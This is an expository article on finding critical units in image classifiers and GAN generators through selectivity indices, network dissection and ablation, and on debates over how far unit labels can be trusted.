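# Critical units in deep networks: finding them by dissection and ablation, and using them to generate and edit data

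## Units, ablation and selectivity

A deep neural network is a computer program that passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the word "bedroom". Each layer contains many small numerical elements called units. Training, rather than a programmer, shapes the units by adjusting millions of numbers until the outputs are right often enough. Researchers have found that some single units in trained networks respond to things people have words for, such as trees, beds, airplanes, or positive sentiment in a text. Switching off a few of these units, or forcing them on, can change what the network recognises or draws.

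A unit is critical for a behaviour if removing it or forcing its activation, alone or together with a few other units, clearly changes that behaviour. The behaviour must always be named, because a unit may be critical for recognising ski resorts and irrelevant to everything else the network does.

### Layers, units and activations

Most of the early work on single units used convolutional networks, which process images. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each a 7-by-7 grid of learned weights, across a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The total is high where the pixels match the filter's pattern. A rectifier replaces negative totals with zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest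 value in each small neighbourhood. The result for each filter is a 55-by-55 grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, which records where the pattern occurred and how strongly. Four more layers do the same to the maps below them. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit uses all the outputs of the layer below, and a final step converts the result into a probability for each class.

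A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. A unit is one entire feature map in a convolutional layer, or one neuron in a fully connected layer, where its activation is a single number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) use "unit" for both in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have units too. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one), and every layer adds to those numbers. Each layer includes a feed-forward block made of neurons. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) interprets each neuron as measuring how well the list matches a learned pattern, with the neuron's activation setting how much of an associated direction the block adds to the list.

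*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as anything that yields one number per input, including weighted combinations of many neurons. Most experiments on critical units need only the narrow sense, one channel or one neuron.

Training a classifier takes labelled examples. Zeiler and Fergus used 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. After each small batch of images, an algorithm computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. But accuracy on the training images is a poor guide to what the network has learned. Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of some datasets, so that no real pattern connected image to label, and the networks still reached nearly perfect training accuracy by memorising. Researchers therefore prefer held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers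 on images not used in training.

If a researcher picks the twenty units whose removal does the most harm on a set of images, some will be picked by chance, and the harm will look worse on that set than on others. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by ranking units on the training images and measuring the harm on held-out ones.

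### Classifiers and generators

A classifier takes an image and returns a label, while a generator takes a list of random numbers and returns an image. The generators in the first studies of this kind were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*.

Training a GAN involves two networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D receives a sample, sometimes real and sometimes generated, and returns the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks share one score:

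E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real example and E denotes an average. The score is high when D gives real examples a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the score and adjusting G to lower it, by making samples that D gives a higher probability of being real. Early in training, D gives G's crude samples probabilities so close to 0 that the score provides almost no gradient for adjusting G, so in practice it is better to train G to maximise log D(G(z)). If both networks had unlimited capacity and training converged, the generated samples would follow the same distribution as the real data and D would output one half for every input. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach this result. After training, only G is needed to produce an image.

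A GAN is trained without labels, so units in its generator that match trees or ovens can't be a by-product of explicit human categories in the training set. Implicit categories could still play a part, since someone had to choose the images, for example by collecting pictures of kitchens.

The direction of cause and effect also differs between classifiers and GANs. A classifier's unit responds to a lamp that is already in the image. In a GAN trained on kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a unit that is active wherever lampshades appear. Because this unit activates before the image exists, it is part of the computation that draws the lampshade and cannot be detecting it.

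### Ablation and insertion

Ablating a unit means removing its influence by fixing its output, usually at zero, without changing the weights or retraining the network. For a convolutional unit, this sets the whole feature map to zero. For a transformer neuron, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) explains, a zero activation removes the neuron's contribution to the layer's output and leaves the layer's other neurons unchanged. Zero is a convention, and other replacement values can give different results.

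Insertion is the opposite intervention: the experimenter forces the unit to a fixed high value and looks at what appears in the output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, write both operations in one notation. Split a layer's activations into the chosen units U and everything else, R, and let f stand for the remaining layers of the generator. Then

- the original image is f(U, R)
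- the image with U ablated is f(0, R)
- the image with U inserted is f(k, R), where k is a constant chosen for the kind of object

Because feature maps have a spatial layout, the experimenter can restrict either operation to certain positions, for example to try to add a door to only one wall of a building.

Ablating units one at a time can miss important units when they are redundant. Suppose a network has two units, A and B. Each outputs 1 when the picture contains a bed and 0 when it doesn't, and the network returns "bedroom" if their sum is at least 1. On a picture with a bed, the sum is 2. Removing either unit lowers it to 1, so the network still returns "bedroom", and a researcher who tests units one at a time will record both as unimportant. Removing both makes the sum 0 for every picture, so the network never returns "bedroom".

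Redundancy, where several units carry the same information, is fairly common in practice. In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020, "airplane" and "head" each matched more than one unit in the last convolutional layer.

In the toy case, forcing A to 1 on a picture of a beach makes the network return "bedroom", so activating A can change the output even though ablating it did not. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 makes each unit indispensable, although A and B still respond to the same pictures with the same strength. Whether a unit is critical therefore depends on how later layers combine its output with others, which can't be determined by observing the unit alone.

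### The class selectivity index

Watching the unit is still where most studies begin, and they need a number for how specialised it is. Morcos and colleagues adapted one from neuroscience. Take the unit's mean activation for each class. Call the highest of these means m, and call the mean across all the other classes r. Then

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

The activation of a feature map is first averaged over all positions. A unit with a mean response of 6 to beds and 2 to the other classes scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit with the same mean response to every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

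The index misses units that carry a little information about every class, as Morcos and colleagues point out. Suppose a unit responds to five classes with activations of 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, and hardly varies within a class. Its activation identifies the class every time, but its selectivity is (6 − 4.75) / (6 + 4.75), or about 0.12. Because of this limitation, they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which is high for such a unit, and report similar results.

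High scores can also mislead. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, computed the index for units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They sampled 2,239 units from its second fully connected layer, and 1,487 scored above 0.9. One of the most selective units, with a score of about 0.9, responded most strongly, on average, to pictures of Monarch butterflies, but at least one picture of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the butterfly pictures did.

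The index is limited because it compares only averages. A score of 0.9 means that the average response to the preferred class is 19 times the average for the rest. A unit that does not respond to most pictures can easily reach that ratio, even if it responds inconsistently to butterflies. Another unit, in the layer below, scored 0.92 but gave no response to 72 of the 1,241 butterfly pictures. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from the rest, more than 99% of the pictures that passed were false alarms. That percentage is high in large part because butterflies made up only 1,241 of some 720,000 pictures. If just 2% of the other pictures had passed, they would already have outnumbered the butterflies by more than ten to one. The results still show, more narrowly, that a selective unit need not be a reliable detector.

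### Where the approach came from

Both parts of the method, recording single units and removing them, have older counterparts in brain research. Lesion studies related damage in a part of the brain to the abilities that an animal or patient had lost. Single-cell recording measured what one neuron responds to. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) traces this recording work from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, to later reports of "concept cells" that respond selectively to individual objects despite large changes in appearance. Silencing one chosen neuron is technically hard in a living brain, but in an artificial network it takes a line of code, and the experimenter can record every other unit at the same time.

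The opposing idea, that a network spreads each concept over many units, is just as old. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), begins its history with Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on such distributed representations.

Work by Zeiler and Fergus drove much of the early study of single units in image classifiers. They picked one activation in a trained network, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the layers approximately in reverse to reconstruct the pattern in the image that had caused it. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. One set of images that activated the same fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstruction showed that the map was responding to the grass behind the objects.

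They also slid a grey square over pictures and watched how the output changed. In one picture with several objects, the most active fifth-layer map responded to human faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on a dog, so the strongest response did not show which part of the picture the classification relied on.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two networks of identical design, one trained to name objects and the other to name scenes such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they showed online workers the 60 image regions that activated it most and asked for a common theme. The scene network had more units that detected objects than the object network did, although it was trained only on scene labels. They also removed segments from pictures one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the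 classification, until the network got the scene wrong. Of the last versions it still recognised as bedrooms, 87% kept the bed and 21% kept the window.

The two experiments showed that the network had units that respond to beds and that it relied on beds in the picture. They don't show that it relied on the bed units, because neither experiment altered the units directly.

### Four questions

Closing that gap takes other designs, and each answers a question of its own.

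To test whether a unit tracks a concept, a researcher records its activations and compares them with labels, without intervening in the network. The comparison can use an index such as class selectivity, or it can measure how much the regions where the unit fires overlap with the regions that show the concept. In the toy case, both A and B pass this test perfectly.

Ablation tests whether the trained network uses the unit. In the toy case, a unit can pass the tracking test but fail the ablation test because another unit duplicates it.

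Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn a selective unit in the first place. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, it disables a unit in a network that was trained with that unit present. Accuracy may therefore fall even if the network could have learned to do without the unit. To test whether it could, researchers can penalize selective units during training and measure the accuracy the network reaches. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) ran that experiment on image classifiers in *Selectivity considered harmful*.

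To test whether a unit can produce a concept on demand, researchers force it on (insertion). This test is most informative in a generator, where success produces a visible object such as a tree or door. Even if the test succeeds, the unit may be only one of several ways the network can produce the concept. Bau and colleagues (2020) found a unit in their kitchen generator that matched parts of windows, but some generated kitchens had windows even when the unit was inactive.

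## Matching units to named concepts

Class labels are often too coarse to show what a unit responds to. A network trained to name scenes has no class called "tree", so the class selectivity index can't show that one of its units responds to trees. Network dissection instead compares a unit's feature map with a map of the pixels in the same picture that show a given concept.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method using Broden, a collection of images in which people had already labelled the objects, parts, materials and textures. Later versions label the images with a segmentation model, a separate network trained to classify what each pixel shows. This made it possible to study generators, because newly generated images have no human labels.

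### How dissection labels a unit

In 2020, Bau and colleagues dissected VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers that was trained to sort photographs from the Places365 collection into 365 kinds of scene. The procedure for each unit has six steps.

1. Run held-out photographs through the network and record the unit's feature map for each one. In the last convolutional layer this is a grid of 14 by 14 numbers.
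2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring values.
3. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions, counted over all the photographs together. The unit "fires" wherever its activation is above that level.
4. Run the segmentation model on the same photographs to find the pixels that show each of 1,825 concepts, which include objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
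5. For each concept, count the pixels where the unit fires and the concept is present, and divide by the number of pixels where at least one of the two is true. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and discard the label if that IoU is below 4%.

Suppose a unit fires on 1% of pixels, a concept covers 2%, and the two overlap on 0.5%. Together they cover 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5% of pixels, so the IoU is 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%. If the unit fired independently of the concept, the expected overlap would be 1% of 2%, or 0.02% of pixels, and the IoU would be about 0.7%.

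The fixed 1% threshold limits the IoU a unit can reach on a large concept. If sky covers 20% of all pixels, a unit that fires only on sky overlaps it on at most 1% of all pixels, so its IoU can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. If a concept covers more than a quarter of all pixels, the maximum IoU is below the 4% needed for a match, so no unit can be labeled with that concept.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each pairing of a unit with a concept. They treat "the unit fires at this pixel" and "the concept is at this pixel" as two yes-or-no variables and choose the threshold that maximises I/H on a separate set of images. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the pair. The ratio is 0 if the variables are unrelated and 1 if each determines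 the other. Under this rule, a unit for sky can fire on 18% of the pixels. If sky covers 20% of the pixels and the unit fires on sky in 15% of them, the IoU is 15 / (18 + 20 − 15), or about 65%.

Scores from the two thresholding rules aren't comparable. With chosen thresholds, one unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables at an IoU of 34%, and one in a generator of living rooms matched sofas at 29%. The 2020 study returned to the fixed 1% rule for both classifiers and generators.

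### Concept units in classifiers

Bau and colleagues found that the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of concepts, and some concepts matched several units. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25).

Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the training set had no airplane label. It had five aviation classes, such as "hangar" and "runway", but pictures in those classes don't always contain an airplane. The researchers checked the unit's label on other pictures from ImageNet, a collection in which people labelled the main object of each photograph and which has two airplane classes, airliner and warplane. They counted a picture as containing an airplane if the unit's highest activation anywhere in it exceeded 23.4. This rule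 reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane pictures the rule accepts and the share of other pictures it rejects.

The number of concept units depends heavily on what the network learned to do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared networks by counting the distinct concepts that a layer's units matched. As in the 2014 comparison, networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture units and few object units. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour units, which makes sense because it never received colour as input.

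They also followed single units through training. One began as a unit for roads and later became a unit for cars. When they retrained an object classifier on scenes, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. Of the 256 units in the layer, 139 kept the same label throughout that retraining. A unit's label may therefore no longer apply after further training.

### Concept units in generators

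For generators, the same procedure compares a unit's feature map with a segmentation of the image the network produces. Bau and colleagues dissected a Progressive GAN generator with 15 convolutional layers, trained on photographs of kitchens. Object units were most common in its fifth layer, rather than in the last layers as in the classifier. In that fifth layer, 19 units matched whole objects, 41 matched parts, one matched a material and six matched colours.

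*GAN Dissection* found the same progression in a generator of living rooms. In the first layer, no units matched objects except two that loosely matched ceilings. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours. A generator's final output is pixels, so it is not surprising that its last layers deal with surface detail.

Unit 314 in the kitchen generator, the window unit mentioned earlier, was inactive in some images with windows. Even so, a threshold on its highest activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, one covering more than 5% of the picture.

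Many units may match the same concept. Bau and colleagues found that 65 of the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator matched sofas. In a generator of conference rooms, separate units matched a person's head and body.

### Are single units special?

A layer with 256 units describes each position in a picture with 256 numbers, but a different set of 256 numbers could hold the same information. For example, we could replace a unit for beds and a unit for trees with their sum and their difference. A later layer could recover the old values by adding and subtracting, so no information would be lost, but each new unit would mix beds with trees. If named concepts were just as easy to find in such mixtures, there would be no reason to study the original units themselves.

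Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on scenes. They multiplied the layer's output f(x) by a random rotation Q, a 256-by-256 matrix that mixes all the units, and dissected the mixtures. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation destroys no information, because undoing it before applying the rest of the network, g, gives the original answer, g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

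Zhou and colleagues confirmed in their longer study that a network can also learn to use the rotated version. They froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones, which reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated input and 51.9% with the original.

So looking at many directions does not explain why units match named concepts, and a network can reach good accuracy without the match. Earlier work had found random mixtures of units as easy to interpret as the units themselves. One likely reason for the different result is that people judged the mixtures by the few pictures that activated them most. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated unit whose top pictures consistently look like heads, although its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit for heads.

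Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of concept units in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. The researchers suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its layers as it learns.

### Checks against people

Bau and colleagues compared dissection with human judgement on the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator. For each unit, five to nine online workers looked at the pictures that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 5%, and 104 of those labels matched the workers' word. Most of the others were near misses, such as "ottoman" for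 "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". A second group of workers judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate.

The result is good, but it applies only to units that people could name, so it gives no error rate for labels on the other 311 units.

Hand-labelled pictures gave a weaker result in 2017. Bau and colleagues asked workers whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches for a unit in AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of dissection's labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the last layer by type of concept, workers accepted 75% of dissection's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels.

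### Objections to the labels

The segmentation model is unreliable. Its average IoU against human labels is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. Unit 150's score of 9.0% measures its agreement with the regions the model marks as airplanes, which may differ a good deal from the real ones. The ImageNet test partly addresses this problem because people supplied its labels, as does the 2017 study, which found concept units without any segmentation model. The problem is harder for generators, since a distorted image may resemble nothing in the segmentation model's training data. In an older bedroom generator, the model detected sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues removed many of these false labels by leaving out units whose top images were statistically far from real photographs.

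Dissection also can't find a concept that isn't in its dictionary. One unit in the living-room generator responded to letterboxing, the white stripes at the top and bottom of some pictures. People recognised it easily, but the segmentation model had no such category, so the unit got no confident label. It was one of 47 units that people named consistently but dissection did not.

The images that activate a unit most strongly may mislead people too. In the five cases where workers rejected dissection's label, they had seen only the top 20 images, while dissection had used 1,000. People called one of these units "sofa", but in the larger sample it fired mostly on ceilings.

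Activation maximisation, which generates an image to excite one unit as strongly as possible, can also mislead about what the unit detects. Gale and colleagues showed people sets of these images for units in AlexNet and asked whether each set had an object in common. Fewer than 5% of units in the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected layer had sets in which at least 80% of viewers saw a common object. Everyone saw dogs in the set for one of these units, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

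The philosopher Timo Freiesleben points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that even the best examples in the 2017 study have an IoU of only about 30%, and that the study doesn't justify 4% as enough for a label. Only about a quarter of the concepts in the dictionary matched any unit of ResNet, the network with the most concept units. Up to 37 of its units shared the label "airplane", which fits poorly with the idea that one unit stores one concept.

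Some of these objections can be answered. Large concepts have a low maximum IoU because of the activation threshold, which was even stricter in the 2017 study (the top 0.5% of activations). At a 1% threshold, a unit that fires independently of a concept has an expected IoU of at most 1%, so a score of 4% is evidence of some relationship, although choosing the best of more than a thousand concepts makes a high score by chance more likely. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many units get labels but not the ranking of networks. That supports comparisons between networks, but Freiesleben is right that an IoU of 4% doesn't make a unit a good map of its concept. He also asks for evidence that removing a unit removes the concept's role in the prediction, which dissection alone can't provide.

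### The dispute over "object detectors"

The 2017 study calls a unit with an IoU above 4% a "detector". Gale and colleagues, who found that Monarch butterfly units with high selectivity scores still missed many butterflies, dispute the word. They measured how the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks responded to whole ImageNet pictures, which include school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. On average, pictures of buses activated the units more than other pictures did, but the activations for the two groups overlapped heavily. None of the three units met an earlier standard, which required at least 75% of the 60 most activating pictures to show the object.

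The figures for unit 150 show how both sides can be right. The unit carries a lot of information about airplanes, but it can't reliably identify them on its own. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or roughly 0.2% of the pictures. Suppose the unit accepts 85.6% of the airplanes and wrongly accepts 14.4% of the other pictures, which is one way to reach its balanced accuracy. Then about 99% of the pictures it accepts would show something other than an airplane.

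Gale and colleagues concede that whether to call a unit a "detector" is a matter of terminology. One could reserve the word for units that never err, or also apply it to units that produce more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They think the units they examined respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with an object. "Responds to airplanes" is a safer description of unit 150 than "detects airplanes", and the dissection results hold with either description.

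Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, do contain units that never err. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work in which such networks had to recall a series of words, and some units responded more strongly to one letter or word than to any other. The proposed explanation is that a network holding several words at once needs separate units to keep them from blending. An image classifier handles one picture at a time, so it doesn't need this separation. The recurrent networks were also far smaller, so size might explain the difference instead.

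### Labels without a fixed dictionary

Newer methods don't need pixel labels. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to matching pictures and phrases. The researcher supplies any set of pictures and any list of candidate words. CLIP scores every picture against every word, which gives each word a column of scores. Averaging the unit's feature map to one number per picture gives the unit a column too. The method then labels the unit with the word whose column is most similar to the unit's column.

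With this method, adding "letterbox" to the dictionary only requires typing it. But averaging the feature map discards where in the picture the unit fired, so a unit for beds and a unit for the lamps beside them could easily get the same label.

Other methods change the form of the label, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated concepts. Compositional Explanations gives them labels such as "cat OR dog", while Linear Explanations uses weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". MILAN trains a small language network to describe in free text the pictures that activate a unit most, and Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models to do the same. MAIA lets a language model run its own experiments, such as editing a picture and checking whether the unit still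 responds.

### How far to trust a label

Free-text labels are easy to produce but hard to grade. The usual check is to show people a unit's top pictures and ask whether the label fits. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that this check doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. If a unit fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the right label is "pet", but "animal" also gets a perfect score because it fits every picture on which the unit fires. IoU distinguishes the labels, giving 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

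They turned this into two tests for any scoring method. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds random labels until the concept is twice as large. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five of 18 scoring methods passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The score based on top pictures never fell when the concept became too broad.

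This supports dissection's choice of IoU and weakens the human checks described above, which relied on top pictures. But IoU wasn't the best of the five scores. The researchers also tested the scores on units with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, measuring how well each score ranked right labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the top-picture score 0.67. Correlation probably does better because it uses the full range of activations, whereas IoU reduces them to firing or not firing.

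A label can also depend on which pictures the researcher used. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that works with any labelling method. The researcher draws many new sets of pictures at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and labels the unit again using each one. If 60 sets out of 100 produce "sofa" and 40 produce "ceiling", the unit's label is "sofa" with a confidence of 60%. A stable label can still be wrong. If the dictionary lacks the right word, for instance, every new set is likely to produce the same mistake.

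Human judgement over the whole range of pictures would be better evidence, but it is expensive. In the crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that grading one label on every picture in a large collection would cost about $600. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may not contain a single example. Online workers also gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one picture out of 100, that error rate produces about 13 false sightings for each real one.

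To deal with rarity, the researchers showed workers more of the pictures likely to matter, then corrected the average for the uneven sampling. To handle errors, they combined several workers' answers using an estimate of how often workers are wrong. These steps cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. Across two vision models, Linear Explanations produced the best labels overall, ahead of methods that use large language models to write descriptions. Its labels are weighted mixtures of concepts, so its success suggests that a single word often leaves out part of what a unit responds to.

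## Removing chosen units from a trained classifier

A unit that responds to beds may still be useless for classification, which ablation can test. In 2018 two teams ablated single units in trained image classifiers and reached seemingly incompatible conclusions, in large part because they measured the damage differently. One team reported that selective units matter no more than others, while the other found that removing a single selective unit can severely impair recognition of a class.

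### Selectivity and average damage

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small pictures into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They ablated units one at a time and measured how much the loss (the error score that training reduces) rose on test images. Then they compared the rise caused by removing each unit with that unit's class selectivity.

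Spearman's correlation was used to compare two rankings of the same units, one by selectivity and one by how much damage removing them does. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. For the MNIST network it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. For the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

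The negative correlation between selectivity and importance on CIFAR-10 came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Selectivity rises from layer to layer in these networks, while ablation does more damage in the early layers. Ranking units from all layers together would therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within every layer.

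Morcos and colleagues also tested selectivity indirectly, by comparing it with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights. Engineers often shrink networks by deleting units with a small L1 norm, because such units tend to matter little. If selectivity were a good guide to importance, it should rise with the L1 norm. It did not rise in the ImageNet network, and it fell in the CIFAR-10 network.

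Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying a network through such units, or through images made to excite them, may be misleading. They measured selectivity only for classes, and left open whether the result would hold for features such as wheels or beds.

### Accuracy class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy separately for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and trained each on ImageNet and on the Places scenes. For each ablated unit, they computed the class accuracy drop, which is the share of a class's pictures that the network labels correctly before the ablation minus the share it labels correctly afterwards. Every class had the same number of test pictures, so the drop in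 overall accuracy is the average of the class drops.

One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on the 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15.

The arithmetic explains why the average barely moved. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes the average by 23 / 365, or 0.06 points. Working backwards, an overall loss of 0.2 points corresponds to about 73 points summed over all the classes, and these two classes alone account for 38 of them. (The sum is a net figure, since a few unrelated classes improved slightly.)

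Another unit responded to waterfalls. Removing it lowered the network's accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points, which by itself reduces overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. Accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring" also fell. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit for trade signs on a white background mattered for classifying ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one scene class by over 10 points, though no single ablation in the three layers tested lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Taking the worst of 365 class drops will produce some large values by chance, but chance can't explain the waterfall result. With 200 test pictures per class, a 50-point drop means 100 fewer correct classifications.

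In the same data, removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but more damage to the worst-hit class. The L1 norm predicted both kinds of damage well. Removing units that matched a named concept more closely, as measured by their best IoU, also tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-hit class, though this relationship was weaker than the one for class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that concept units contribute to many classes. A bed, for example, helps to identify bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms.

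To see how units work together, researchers removed several in sequence, each time choosing the unit whose removal would lower one class's accuracy the most. Across all classes, removing five units this way lowered the targeted class's accuracy by an average of about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. For some classes, accuracy was close to zero after 10 to 15 removals. Removing the same number of units at random made almost no difference.

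These averages are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers don't describe using separate pictures to choose the units and to measure the harm. But the gap between 40 points and almost none is too wide for reusing pictures to explain much of it.

### Units against rotated directions

Removing any part of a layer might hurt some class badly. If so, the damage would say little about units in particular. Zhou and colleagues tested this with the random rotations used earlier in network dissection. This time they set one of the mixtures to zero before undoing the rotation. In the same notation as before, with D for the step that zeroes one mixture, the network computes

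g(QᵀDQf(x))

The network then loses one direction that mixes many units, whereas ordinary ablation removes one unit completely.

In both AlexNet and ResNet18, the worst-hit class lost more accuracy when the researchers removed a unit than when they removed a random direction. Removing a unit also reduced overall accuracy slightly more, but the gap was so small that the researchers had to magnify it a thousand times on the graph. So the trained networks concentrated information about particular classes in their units. How strongly they did so depended on training, since dropout and batch normalisation both reduced the largest drops in class accuracy.

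If a unit's selectivity shows what the network uses it for, it should also predict which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on scenes five times from different random starting weights. They used the units of three of these networks to fit a simple statistical model that predicted this class from a unit's selectivity for each class. On the units of the other two networks, the model was right 38.1% of the time. A model that used the unit's IoU with each of 1,198 concepts reached 38.7%, one that used the correlation between the unit's activation and each class's predicted probability reached 38.3%, and averaging all three gave 39.1%.

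Guessing uniformly at random among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so the observations do help predict what ablation will do, although the predictions were still wrong for about three units in five. Across the 512 units in the two test networks, the best single measure predicted 198 correctly and the worst predicted 195, so there is no reason to prefer one of the three measures.

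### The ski resort test

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues asked how few units a VGG-16 scene classifier depends on to recognize a class. They removed the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal impaired recognition of that class. For "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

They then removed units in groups and measured two things: the accuracy for ski resorts and the accuracy over all 365 classes.

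| Units removed | "Ski resort" against all other classes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

After the 20 units most important for ski resorts were removed, the network could hardly tell a ski resort from anything else, but its accuracy over all classes was almost unchanged. When only those 20 units were kept, it could still pick out ski resorts but lost most of its ability to name scenes. The pattern held for the other classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

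The ski resort figures, like the one for unit 150, are balanced accuracies. They measure a two-way choice between "ski resort" and "something else". Zhou and colleagues counted how many pictures of a class received the right label out of 365 possible labels, so their accuracies are on a different scale.

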